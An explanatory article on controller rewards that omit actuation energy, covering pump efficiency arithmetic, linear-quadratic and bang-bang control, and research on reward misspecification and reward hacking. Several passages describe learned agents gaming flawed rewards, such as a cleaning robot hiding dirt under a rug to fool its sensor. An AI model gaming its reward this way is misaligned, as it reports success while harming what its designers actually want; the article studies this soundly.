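# Incomplete reward accounting: when a controller's score leaves out the energy it spends

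## What does it mean for a reward to leave out a cost?

Incomplete reward accounting is a fault in how people score automatic controllers. The score measures what a controller achieves but omits part of what it uses, most often energy. A controller can then earn better scores while the whole machine draws as much power as before, or more. The fault can appear wherever acting on a system uses energy or other resources, for instance when air jets cut the drag on a vehicle or motors drive the legs of a robot.

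A controller is a rule that turns measurements into actions. A simple example is a thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches a heater on or off. The heater is the actuator, the part that carries out the action, and the power it draws is the actuation power. In *Active Flow Control for Bluff Body Drag Reduction Using Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a more elaborate controller in a simulation of air flowing past a square block, a simple model of the blunt back of a road vehicle. A neural network takes readings from 64 pressure sensors on the block's rear face and sets the strength of two jets near the rear edges, which blow and suck air. The aim is to reduce drag, the force with which the air holds the block back.

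An engineer can write such a rule by hand or have a computer search for it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and adjusts its rule so that the rewards add up to more over time. Researchers in this field call the rule a policy, which is another word for controller. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive rewards as it brings a mug closer to the sink and a negative one if it breaks the mug. The search has access only to these numbers, so if breaking the mug carried no negative reward, nothing in the training would discourage it.

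Let J(π) stand for the reported reward of a controller π, the score on which people train or judge it. Let T(π) stand for the true objective: what the designer wants, with every cost that matters counted. The omitted cost C(π) is whatever belongs in T and is missing from J, so

T(π) = J(π) − C(π).

Much depends on the π inside C. Suppose the omitted cost were the same for every controller, like the standby power of the control computer. Leaving it out would then shift every total by the same amount, and the best controller on the score would still be the best in truth. Actuation power does not behave like that. Replace a controller π with another, π′, and the true objective changes by

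T(π′) − T(π) = [J(π′) − J(π)] − [C(π′) − C(π)].

Training responds only to the first bracket, so it favors even a tiny improvement in the score, however much C increases. Whenever C rises by more than the score does, the true objective falls. C can vary a great deal between controllers with similar scores. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning reveals energy-efficient control strategies for turbulent drag reduction* (Tonti and Vinuesa, 2026) found more than a tenfold spread in actuation cost among four learned controllers whose drag reductions were within three percentage points of each other.

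*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a toy world where the omitted cost can be counted exactly. A cleaning robot moves on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor reads a covered patch as clean. The true objective counts deliveries to the bin. The cost counts covered patches, plus any load the robot still holds when the episode ends. Osei proves that the rise in the sensor's score over an episode always equals deliveries plus cost. A program trained on the sensor alone raised the score by 2 and delivered nothing, so the whole rise was cost. When Osei added a penalty for covering dirt and for undelivered loads, the trained program raised the score by 3, with two deliveries and one load still on board. The identity is exact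 because Osei designed the cost to equal the difference between the score's rise and the number of deliveries. In a real pipe or robot, someone has to measure the cost before subtracting it.

### A pump, with and without control

A pump draws 1000 W to push water through a pipe. Engineers fit actuators to the pipe wall that disturb the flow to reduce friction, and the pump now needs only 700 W to deliver the same water. But the actuators draw 350 W, so the plant's total power use rises from 1000 W to 1050 W.

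Flow control researchers describe such a case with three numbers, and *Money versus Time* (Frohnapfel, Hasegawa and Quadrio, 2012) sets them out together. P₀ is the pump power with the controller off (the no-control baseline), P is the pump power with it on, and A is the actuation power. The raw saving is (P₀ − P)/P₀, here 30%. The net energy saving also subtracts the actuation power, so it is (P₀ − P − A)/P₀, here minus 5%. The gain is the pump power saved divided by the actuation power, (P₀ − P)/A, here 300/350, or about 0.86.

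To see the problem with the raw saving, suppose a gentler controller only reduces the same pump's power to 850 W, but its actuators draw 30 W.

| | Strong control | Gentle control |
|---|---|---|
| Pump power | 700 W | 850 W |
| Actuation power | 350 W | 30 W |
| Total | 1050 W | 880 W |
| Raw saving | 30% | 15% |
| Net energy saving | −5% | 12% |
| Gain | 0.86 | 5 |

A designer who scores the two controls on raw saving will choose the strong one, which is worse than both the gentle one and switching everything off.

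The net saving equals (A/P₀) × (G − 1), where G is the gain, so it is positive exactly when the gain exceeds 1. *Steady streamwise transpiration control in turbulent pipe flow* (2016) gives the same condition for blowing and suction through a pipe wall. A high gain does not guarantee a large net saving. For example, actuators that draw 1 W and save 20 W have a gain of 20 and a net saving of 1.9%.

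This arithmetic holds only if the pump delivers water at the same rate in both cases. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that lower friction directly reduces pumping power only at a constant flow rate. If the operator holds the pressure constant instead, successful control increases the flow, and the pump's power goes up.

### Missing, underweighted or badly measured

The pump score above leaves out actuation power entirely. A designer can also include it but give it too little weight. A reward term that penalizes action is called a control penalty, and the designer picks its weight. In the pump example both quantities are in watts, so the right weight is 1. With a weight of 0.4, the strong control scores 300 − 140 = 160 and the gentle one 150 − 12 = 138, so the wrong controller still ranks first. With a weight of 0.5, the scores are 125 and 135, so the ranking is correct even though the weight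 is half what it should be. But the strong control still scores above zero, the score for doing nothing, when it should score below it.

A reward may also penalize something else in place of the energy spent. Xia and colleagues compared two rewards for their square block. The first, which follows earlier work on cylinders, is the drag reduction minus 0.2 times the size of the sideways force on the block. Penalizing this force restrains the jets indirectly, because strong lopsided blowing pushes the wake to one side. But in their formula, the power a jet draws grows with the cube of its speed, and the sideways force has no fixed relation to that power. Their own reward is the power saved through lower drag minus the power the jets consume. Both terms are powers, so the designer has no weight to tune.

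Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify flawed rewards slightly differently. Their categories are misweighting, "ontological" faults (the reward captures the right idea with the wrong quantity) and scope faults (the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area or time). They class a reward that altogether ignores the political cost of restrictions in a pandemic simulator as ontological, so their categories only partly match the faults described here. They trained programs on nine deliberately flawed rewards, and the true objective dropped in five cases. One of the four rewards that gave something too little weight did damage, as did the reward that ignored political cost. Nine cases that the experimenters built themselves cannot show how often flawed rewards cause harm, but they do show that a flawed reward does not always do so.

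One of the nine has the same structure as the pump, with insulin in place of electricity. The controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its reward measures only health risk. Pan and colleagues argue that for a patient short of money, the true objective is the expected bill for emergency visits, at about $1,350 each, and insulin, at about $0.32 a unit. Larger neural networks lowered the risk more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin and the total bill went up. At those prices, one avoided visit pays for roughly 4,200 units. A controller that uses more extra insulin than that per avoided visit spends more on insulin than it saves on visits, which corresponds to a gain below 1 for the pump.

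### Why designers leave costs out

Pan and colleagues write that designers settle for rewards that are easier to measure or optimise than the thing they want. Actuation power is often hard to measure when designers write the reward. A flow simulation gives the drag directly, but the electricity a real blowing system uses depends on its compressor, ducts and valves, which may not exist yet. *Global effect of local skin friction drag reduction*, a 2016 study of drag control over a flat surface, states that real actuators will lose additional energy and that nobody can quantify the loss without specifying the control system further.

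Simulators also tend to leave out the energy used for control. In the channel simulation of Tonti and Vinuesa, the controller sets the speed of the fluid at the wall. The flow solver takes that speed as given, so the energy needed to produce it is counted only if researchers calculate it separately, as these two did. Calculating it under ideal conditions may not change much. In the 2016 study, neglecting the pressure difference between the air supply and the flow makes the power for uniform blowing so small that the net saving nearly equals the drag reduction. Some of the more careful accounts still omit part of the energy a real system would use. *Reynolds-dependence of turbulent skin-friction drag reduction induced by spanwise forcing* (2015), which states that drag reduction alone should not characterise an active technique, computes the control power without the mechanical losses of a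 real actuator.

A penalty may also slow learning. Early in training a program acts more or less at random, and random actions are penalised immediately but rarely help, so the program may settle on doing very little. The cleaning robot gives some indirect support. Osei trained the penalised program for 800 episodes, against 500 for the unpenalised one, and gave it demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the demonstrations dropped out of memory partway through training, and performance slid back towards that of the unpenalised program. Osei's explanation is that covering dirt takes a single action, while delivering it takes a sequence of them, which makes honest cleaning hard to discover. That difficulty, rather than the penalty, may have slowed learning, and the experiment does not separate the two.

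*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, shows that leaving terms out of a reward is in most cases not a harmless simplification, though some designers may regard it as one.

### Reward hacking, or a reporting error?

AI researchers have studied rewards that don't match what the designer intended. They usually call the reported reward the "proxy reward" and the true objective the "true reward". When a learner does well on the proxy reward but badly on the true reward, they call it reward hacking or specification gaming, often interchangeably. Whether these terms cover a reward that omits an actuator's energy use depends partly on which definition is used.

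Most current definitions of reward hacking are broad enough to cover an omitted energy cost. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes it as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that the proxy greatly overestimate the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders, as happens with the strong and gentle pump controls. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists an omitted energy cost among its examples of reward hacking. In that example, a drone earns reward for covering users with a signal and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low.

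Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a stricter test. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and optimising the proxy must then make the true reward lower than it was under that policy. If the base policy is to leave the pump's actuators off, actuation power is always zero, so the reported reward equals the true objective and the correlation is perfect (provided the pump's power fluctuates at all). Turning on the strong control raises total power from 1000 W to 1050 W, so the pump meets both conditions. No amount of data from the uncontrolled system could have exposed the fault. If the actuators had drawn 290 W, the net saving would have been 1%, and the score would have overstated it thirtyfold. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that hacking, since in their view a mediocre result need not count.

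One argument for calling the omission an ordinary reporting error is that many flow controllers are never trained. They apply a fixed pattern of blowing or wall motion that a researcher chose by hand. If the researcher publishes only the raw saving, without subtracting the energy the control uses, the paper is misleading, but no learner has exploited anything. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, proposes reserving the term for the exploitation of a faulty reward during training, as distinct from a model cheating on a task set out in its instructions. It argues that one cannot diagnose such exploitation in isolation from a training process, which a hand-chosen blowing pattern does not have.

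The word "hacking" is a poor fit even for some trained controllers. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a teaching exercise in which a reward of +20 for falling into a pit made the pit the best place to go, and the learner went there in all ten runs. It calls the program's behavior "behaving correctly with respect to a badly specified objective". With a reward of +5, the pit was no longer the best choice, but the learner still ended up there because it had trained too little, and this was at first mistaken for reward hacking. A controller could likewise waste power because its reward favors doing so or because it has trained too little. To tell which, one has to ask whether a better-trained controller would score higher on the same reward while wasting less.

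*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misspecification from hacking in a way that fits the energy case fairly well. A reward is misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outcomes. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves behaviour towards whatever raises the proxy and degrades the true objective. On that reading, the pump's score is misspecified whoever designed the controller, but hacking arises only when a search uses the score. The repair therefore differs too. For a hand-built controller, adding the omitted 350 W to the published 700 W corrects the figure, and nothing else needs to change. For a trained controller, the same sum reveals the loss but doesn't change the controller, which was trained on a score that left out those 350 W.

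## What does the best controller do when effort is free?

A search trained on an incomplete score moves towards whatever that score favors. For one family of problems, engineers can work out exactly where it would end up. The family is called the linear-quadratic regulator. A regulator holds some quantity near a target, for instance a motor at its set speed. Let x be the deviation from the target and u the input, meaning whatever the actuator does. "Linear" means that the rate of change of x is a weighted sum of x and u. "Quadratic" means that the cost adds up squares over time, with a price r on each unit of squared input:

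J = ∫ (x² + r u²) dt.

Control engineers minimise a cost and reinforcement learning maximises a reward, but the two differ only in sign. The term r u² is a control penalty with weight r. Rudolf Kalman solved the problem in a 1960 paper. In the textbook *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control Theory*, Liberzon (2011) calls that paper a must-read.

In *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems*, a chapter of their textbook, Kwakernaak and Sivan (1972) first try to minimise the deviation alone. This generally leads to "indefinitely large input amplitudes", so they add a penalty on effort as a second term.

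### One number to control

Take the system

dx/dt = −x + u,

and start it at x = 1. With the controller off, u is zero and x dies away by itself as e^(−t). The cost is then the integral of e^(−2t), which is 0.5. This is the no-control baseline.

Now let the controller push back in proportion to the deviation, u = −kx. Engineers call k the feedback gain. It is not the gain of the pump example, though the two turn out to be related. The deviation now dies away as e^(−(1+k)t), so

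- the state cost, ∫x² dt, is 1/(2(1+k));
- the squared effort, ∫u² dt, is k²/(2(1+k));
- the total is J = (1 + r k²)/(2(1+k)).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives r k² + 2 r k − 1 = 0, and the positive root is

k = −1 + √(1 + 1/r).

Perhaps some cleverer rule, not proportional to x, would do better still. It would not, and the proof is short. For any input with a finite cost, the quantity rk·x² starts at rk and ends at zero, so its rate of change, 2rk·x(−x + u), integrates to −rk. Adding rk and that integral to J therefore changes nothing. After the addition, the equation for k lets the terms collapse into

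J = rk + r ∫ (u + kx)² dt.

The last integral cannot be negative, and it is zero only if u = −kx at every moment. So this feedback is the best possible controller, and its cost is r times k.

Suppose the true price of effort is r = 1. The best feedback gain is then 0.414, and the total cost is also 0.414, which is 17% below the cost of 0.5 with no control. A designer who sets r = 0.01 instead gets a gain of 9.05. The state cost drops from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the designer can report a 90% improvement. Even with effort included at the low price, the total falls by 82%. At the true price, however, effort adds 4.07 and the total is 4.12, about eight times the cost with no control.

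| Price used in the design | Feedback gain k | State cost | Effort at the true price of 1 | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller off | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 9.05 | 0.05 | 4.07 | 4.12 |
| 0.0001 | 99.0 | 0.005 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

The state cost is only 0.5 to begin with, so it can never fall by more than that. The effort has no such limit, and for large k it grows almost in proportion to k.

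By the formula for J, at a true price of 1 the controller beats the baseline only if (1 + k²)/(2(1+k)) is less than 1/2. This requires 1 + k² < 1 + k, which for positive k means k < 1. With any feedback gain above 1, the controller does worse than if it were switched off. As with the pump, the state cost saved must exceed the effort spent. Here the ratio of the two is 1/k, which is below 1 when k is above 1.

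A feedback gain of 1 is optimal when the weight on effort is 1/3, so a designer here can understate the true weight by up to a factor of three and still do no worse than the baseline of no feedback. Larger understatements do worse because the weight is wrong, not because feedback can't help this system. Baram's *Estimability and Regulability of Linear Systems* calls a system regulable if optimal feedback costs strictly less than no feedback. The example is regulable at every weight r, since its best cost, √(r² + r) − r, always stays below 0.5, the cost without feedback, though the margin is tiny when the weight is high (at r = 10 the best cost is 0.488).

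Comparing a controller with leaving it off works only if the system settles by itself. If the sign of one term is changed, so that dx/dt = x + u, the deviation grows without limit unless something pushes back. Leaving the controller off then has infinite cost, so any controller that stabilises the system does better. Giving effort too little weight in the design still raises the true cost. When the true weight is r = 1, the best feedback gain is 2.41, with a cost of 2.41, while a design at r = 0.01 produces a gain of 11.05 and a true cost of 6.12. A designer who only checks that the controller does better than leaving it off will not notice the increase.

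For the same unstable system, Liberzon also considers the opposite omission, where the cost includes the input but not the deviation. The optimal controller then does nothing, and the cost is zero while x grows exponentially.

### Where the price comes from

In textbooks, the designer usually adjusts the effort weight r until the behavior looks right. Kwakernaak and Sivan suggest solving the problem for many values of r, plotting accumulated error against accumulated squared input, and picking the point where the error is small enough and the input is not excessive. Used this way, r stands in for a limit on the input.

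Their example is an electric motor that must hold a set speed. Its equation has the same form as the one above, with different constants. The speed may start up to 100 radians per second off target, the input should stay within 3 volts, and they settle on a weight on effort of about 1000 in the units of that problem. The formula for the feedback gain confirms the choice, since a deviation of 100 calls for about 2.8 volts at that weight but about 31 volts at a weight of 10. The weight of 1000 serves to keep the amplifier within its range and does not reflect the cost of electricity.

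A small r may be exactly right if energy costs almost nothing and the actuator is strong. The accounting is incomplete when the true objective penalizes effort more than the design did, and this can't be detected from the mathematics of the regulator. Squared input may also be the wrong measure of effort. It is proportional to power for a voltage across a resistor, but not for the jets that Xia and colleagues simulated.

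### Cheap control

Control theorists use the term "cheap control" for the case where r, the weight on effort, shrinks towards zero. In the example, k grows roughly as 1/√r. The designer's computed cost shrinks as √r, while the cost at the true effort weight of 1 grows as 1/(2√r). Each hundredfold cut in r therefore makes the computed cost about ten times smaller and the true cost about ten times larger.

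The input also becomes larger and briefer as r falls, since it starts at −k and decays over a time of about 1/(1+k). The area under it approaches 1 in magnitude. In the limit it is an impulse, infinitely strong and with no duration, that moves x from 1 to 0 at once. The state cost is then zero and the squared effort is infinite.

No actual controller reaches that limit, so at r = 0 the problem has no best solution, because every controller can be improved on. Liberzon gives a simpler case. If dx/dt = u and u is unbounded, there is no fastest way to get from 0 to 1, because a stronger input always gets there sooner. The general formula for the regulator also fails at r = 0, since it divides by r.

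Glizer (2016), in *Singular Infinite Horizon Quadratic Control of Linear Systems with Known Disturbances*, studies systems in which some inputs are penalized and others are not. He adds a small penalty to the unpenalized inputs, solves that problem, and lets the added penalty shrink toward zero. This yields the lowest value the objective can approach and a sequence of feedback rules that approach it. *Measuring Singularity of Generalized Minimizers for Control-Affine Problems* (2008) defines a "degree of singularity" for such problems and finds every value it can take in the linear-quadratic case, but gives only partial answers for nonlinear systems.

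Glizer's mixed case is likely in practice, because a designer may well penalize one actuator's effort and forget another's. Suppose two actuators push on the same x, so that dx/dt = −x + u₁ + u₂, and the correct penalty for both is 1 per unit of squared effort. The optimal feedback divides the work in inverse proportion to the penalties. If the designer sets the penalty to 1 for the first actuator and 0.01 for the second, the second does 100 times as much work. Penalizing the first actuator correctly doesn't restrain the total effort, because the work shifts to the second.

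Larger systems behave less simply. Saberi and Sannuti (1987), in *Cheap and singular controls for linear quadratic regulators*, describe how a small penalty on effort leads to high feedback gains, which produce strong action and split the motion into fast and slow parts. The slow parts matter for accounting because, as Kwakernaak and Sivan show, the scored quantity under cheap control can settle quickly while the input and the rest of the system take much longer. They warn that these "hidden modes" may impair the system's operation.

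One of the book's examples is an aircraft whose controller is scored on pitch, the angle of the nose, with a penalty weight of 0.01 on moving the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail. When the pilot asks for 0.1 radians more pitch, about 6 degrees, the nose gets there quickly, but the controller first commands an elevator deflection of a full radian, or 57 degrees, which is far too large in practice according to the book. Over the next two minutes, the aircraft's forward speed settles about 49 metres per second lower. The linear model is accurate only near normal flight, so this figure is not a prediction. Still, a score on pitch alone would have recorded a success within seconds. In a second version, which also controls speed through the engine, a very small penalty on effort leads to commands for thrust changes faster than the engine can follow.

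For some systems, even unlimited effort does not bring the error to zero. Bringing it to zero is called perfect regulation, and Xie and Petersen's *Perfect Regulation with Cheap Control for Uncertain Linear Systems* works out how close a controller can come when the designer doesn't know the system exactly. Kwakernaak and Sivan prove that perfect regulation is impossible when there are more quantities to control than inputs. It is also impossible when the system has a right-half-plane zero, which means that an input able to hold the output at zero would have to grow forever. In their example of a system with such a zero, reducing the weight on effort from 0.04 towards zero shortens the time constant of the slow part of the response only from about 1.06 seconds to 1 second, even though the feedback gains grow without bound.

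### Why the input jumps between extremes

Real actuators have limits, so no controller can deliver an impulse. Suppose that u must stay between −1 and 1 and that effort carries no price. The tool for this problem is the maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and three co-authors set out in a 1962 book. It introduces a second variable, the costate λ, which measures how much a slightly larger x at that moment would help or harm the rest of the run. At every instant the optimal input must maximise an expression called the Hamiltonian, which for the example is

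H = λ(−x + u) − x²,

where λ obeys dλ/dt = λ + 2x.

The only term in H that contains u is λu. Because this term is linear in u, the best input is the upper limit, +1, when λ is positive and the lower limit, −1, when λ is negative. An input between these limits can be best only when λ is exactly zero. Engineers call control that uses only the two limits bang-bang control.

A penalty on squared effort removes the jumps. The terms with u become λu − ru², a parabola with its peak at u = λ/(2r), so the input follows λ smoothly until it reaches a limit. A penalty on the absolute value of u instead makes the terms λu − r|u|. The best input is then zero while λ lies between −r and r and at a limit otherwise, so it still jumps but is off part of the time.

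For the system that starts at x = 1 with free effort, λ begins negative, so the controller pushes at −1 until x reaches zero after 0.69 time units. From then on, x, λ and the input all stay at zero. The state cost is 0.19, which is 61% below the baseline of 0.5. Effort at its true weight of 1 adds 0.69, so the total is 0.89, which is worse than the baseline. The actuator limit still keeps the total far below the 4.12 of the unbounded design.

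Liberzon works through the standard case, a car that must stop at a given point in the least possible time, with its acceleration limited to the range from −1 to 1. The part of the costate that determines the input is a straight line in time, so it crosses zero at most once. The best plan therefore uses only full acceleration and full braking, with at most one switch between them. (Learned robot controllers often drive their motors in a similar way.) A car at rest one unit from the target needs one second of each, and its squared acceleration over those two seconds adds up to 2. If the car may take four seconds, the plan with the least squared acceleration moves steadily from accelerating to braking, and the total is only 0.19. Doubling the trip time cuts the effort by a factor of about ten, but a score that counts only time leaves out that saving.

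Liberzon extends the result to any linear system with several actuators, each with its own limits. In a minimum-time problem, if each actuator could steer the whole system alone, every actuator runs at one of its limits and switches between them finitely many times. Without that condition, some optimal inputs may take values between the limits, but there is always a bang-bang input that gets the system to its target just as quickly.

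The exceptions arise mostly on singular arcs, stretches where the quantity multiplying u stays at zero and the maximum principle no longer requires u to be at either end of its range. The last phase of the example above, with x held at zero, is a singular arc. Liberzon also gives a nonlinear case in which the whole optimal path is singular. Two variables obey dx₁/dt = x₂² − 1 and dx₂/dt = u, and the task is to bring x₁ from 1 to 0 as fast as possible, with x₂ at zero at both ends. Any nonzero input moves x₂ away from zero, which slows the fall of x₁. The best input is therefore zero throughout, even though the score doesn't penalize effort.

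Another exception concerns the number of switches. In Fuller's problem, the car must again come to rest at the target, but the score is the accumulated squared distance from it rather than the time. The optimal input is bang-bang and switches infinitely often before the car stops, at geometrically shrinking intervals. No motor can do this, so an engineer would have to approximate it. If the score accumulates the distance raised to some other power, one switch is enough for powers up to about 0.35, and higher powers require infinitely many.

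The argument also assumes that the input enters the equations linearly. If it doesn't, as when a jet's effect on a flow grows faster or slower than its speed, H is no longer a straight line in u. The best input may then lie anywhere in the range, so the controller need not run at full power even though the score leaves out effort.

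## When does an omitted cost matter, and when is it harmless?

A controller whose score leaves out the energy it uses will usually use too much, but it may still benefit its owner. Actuators that save 300 W at the pump while drawing 200 W leave the plant 100 W better off, even if a more efficient design would have saved more. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls performance detrimental when it leaves people worse off than if nobody had deployed the system. Theorists more often measure how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, which does not distinguish a wasteful controller that still helps from one that does harm.

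### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when rewarding only part of what people want leaves them worse off. They model the state of the world as a list of numbers called attributes. People value every attribute, so their utility U rises whenever one rises and the rest stay the same. Resources are limited, so the state must satisfy C ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the world reaches that limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

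A robot receives a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes. It changes the world gradually, and the proxy eventually reaches its highest attainable value, or grows forever if there is none. The designer does not control the path the robot takes. When the proxy omits energy cost, the missing attribute is the remaining energy.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If some energy remained, the robot could give up a little of it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute slightly. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, but the final state already has the highest score, so no energy can remain.

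Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that using up all the energy "may not even be suboptimal". If a task turns each unit of energy into one unit of performance, and people value a unit of performance twice as much as a unit of energy, they would want the robot to use all of its energy. A score that ignores energy would then produce the right behavior.

### Performance against energy

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Whichever two attributes the designers reward, utility ends up lower than it started.

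The same arithmetic is easier to follow with two attributes, performance p and energy reserve e. Neither can be negative, p² + e² can be at most 100, and true utility is p + e. The robot starts at (6, 6) and earns reward only for p.

| State (p, e) | Resources used, p² + e² | Reported reward, p | True utility, p + e |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 72 | 6 | 12 |
| (8, 6) | 100 | 8 | 14 |
| (9.74, 2.26) | 100 | 9.74 | 12 |
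| (10, 0) | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Up to (8, 6), the robot has spare resources, so performance rises without reducing the energy reserve. After that, every gain in p reduces e, and each unit of energy adds less performance, from 0.75 units near (8, 6) to about 0.23 near (9.74, 2.26). The last 0.26 units of performance use 2.26 units of energy and take the robot below its starting utility. Stopping at (8, 6) would have been close to ideal, since the best state has p and e both at about 7.07 and a utility of 14.14.

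Whether the robot does harm depends on where it starts and how much energy is worth. From (4, 4) it would also end at (10, 0), but its utility would rise from 8 to 10. If a unit of energy is worth half a unit of performance, the utilities at (6, 6), (8, 6) and (10, 0) are 9, 11 and 10, so the robot passes the best state but still ends with higher utility than it started with. The final state is worse than (6, 6) only if a unit of energy is worth more than two thirds of a unit of performance.

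### When every incomplete score ends badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some worlds, no choice of incomplete proxy avoids the loss. Their second theorem requires that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility at least u is compact, which here means roughly that it does not stretch off to infinity. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any proxy with a missing attribute takes utility below any chosen level, provided the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

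The task that turns energy into performance worth twice as much fails this requirement. If people could borrow energy without limit, they could keep converting it for a net gain forever, and moving in that direction would never become impossible or undesirable. The theorem also shows that whenever the requirement fails, there is some incomplete proxy and some route for the robot along which utility keeps returning to a fixed level, but this does not make every omission safe.

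Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the requirement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The requirement is met if sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows and a few technical conditions hold. Most actuators show similar diminishing returns. In the scalar example of the last section, the controller could remove at most 0.5 of state cost, while effort had no upper limit.

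The lower limit on utility matters as much as the returns. In the table above, e cannot go below zero, so utility never drops below 10. A battery-powered robot has a similar limit because it cannot spend more energy than its battery holds, but a pumping station on the electricity grid can keep drawing power and adding to its bill without limit.

The second theorem holds for every route the robot might take, so a different algorithm would not help. The theorem does assume that optimisation runs to completion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that before that point, small improvements in the proxy improve true utility if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the robot does not waste resources.

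Weak control often has the same property, because its benefit grows in proportion to the push, while squared effort grows with the square of the push. In the scalar example, a feedback gain of 0.1 reduces the state cost by 0.045 and adds an effort cost of 0.0045. This doesn't hold for a compressor that draws power whenever it is running, because even the weakest push then uses a fixed amount of energy.

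### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse and colleagues compare how two rewards rank controllers, rather than which controller optimisation produces. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders, as in the pump example.

A single disagreement of this kind is enough, even if the controllers involved are obscure. The main result covers all policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random. If two rewards never disagree about any two of these policies, either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total.

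A policy's total reward is found by multiplying how often it takes each action in each state by the reward for doing so, then adding up the results. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are those frequencies, and each reward has a direction in which its total rises fastest. If that direction differs between the reward that includes the energy cost and the one that omits it, some small step slightly raises one total and lowers the other. Most points have policies on all sides, so that step leads to a real policy. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

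A score that leaves out actuation power is almost always hackable, however little the power costs. The exceptions are when that cost is the same for every controller or strictly proportional to the score.

If there are only finitely many controllers to choose from, some omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which rooms to clean from an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking. A score that counts only the attic does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The paper's rule of thumb is that the omitted terms together should matter no more than any single term that is kept.

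A pump with a few fixed settings passes a similar check if, for every pair of settings, the difference in actuation power is smaller than the difference in pump power saved. The strong and gentle controls fail because they differ by 320 W in actuation power but 150 W in pump power saved.

### Does training find the bad policy?

Two rewards can count as a hackable pair even if they disagree only about policies that no training run ever visits, because the definition ignores how a learner gets from one policy to another. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking" and consider their definition arguably too strict. Even a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective can make a pair hackable. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a way to solve climate change, so a disagreement about such a policy is of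 little concern.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse the path of training under policy gradient, the usual method of training language models by reinforcement learning. Policy gradient tends to shift probability towards outputs that score above the current average. For a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, they prove that if the reward is wrong only for outputs that the starting model rarely produces, training on it stays close to training on the right reward. The outputs have to be very rare, though, and the limit on their initial probability shrinks exponentially with training time.

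That offers little protection against an omitted energy cost, because the reward is then wrong for every action except doing nothing. A controller that explores by moving its actuators at random encounters the error immediately. The result is more relevant to waste that only a long, coordinated sequence of actions can produce.

Shang and colleagues also find that some reward errors help. Outputs with mediocre rewards can attract probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time, so under-rewarding them can speed up progress on the true objective. For a controller penalized for every action, doing nothing is one such mediocre option. Leaving out the control penalty early in training might therefore help the controller move beyond doing nothing, although the experiments were on language models and do not test this.

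### Nine flawed rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested whether training finds the bad policy. They ran their nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, an Atari game and the diabetes patient described earlier. For each reward, they trained neural networks that differed in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and measured how the true objective changed as the networks grew.

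| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Did the true objective fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
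| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too small a penalty on jerky movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The penalty on acceleration stood in for carbon emissions, so the reward did count energy use. The penalty was too small, but this did no harm. Hard acceleration and braking may also slow traffic, in which case the commute time in the reward already discouraged them, but the experiment does not show whether this is why the small penalty was harmless. By contrast, both rewards that left out a cost entirely did harm, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

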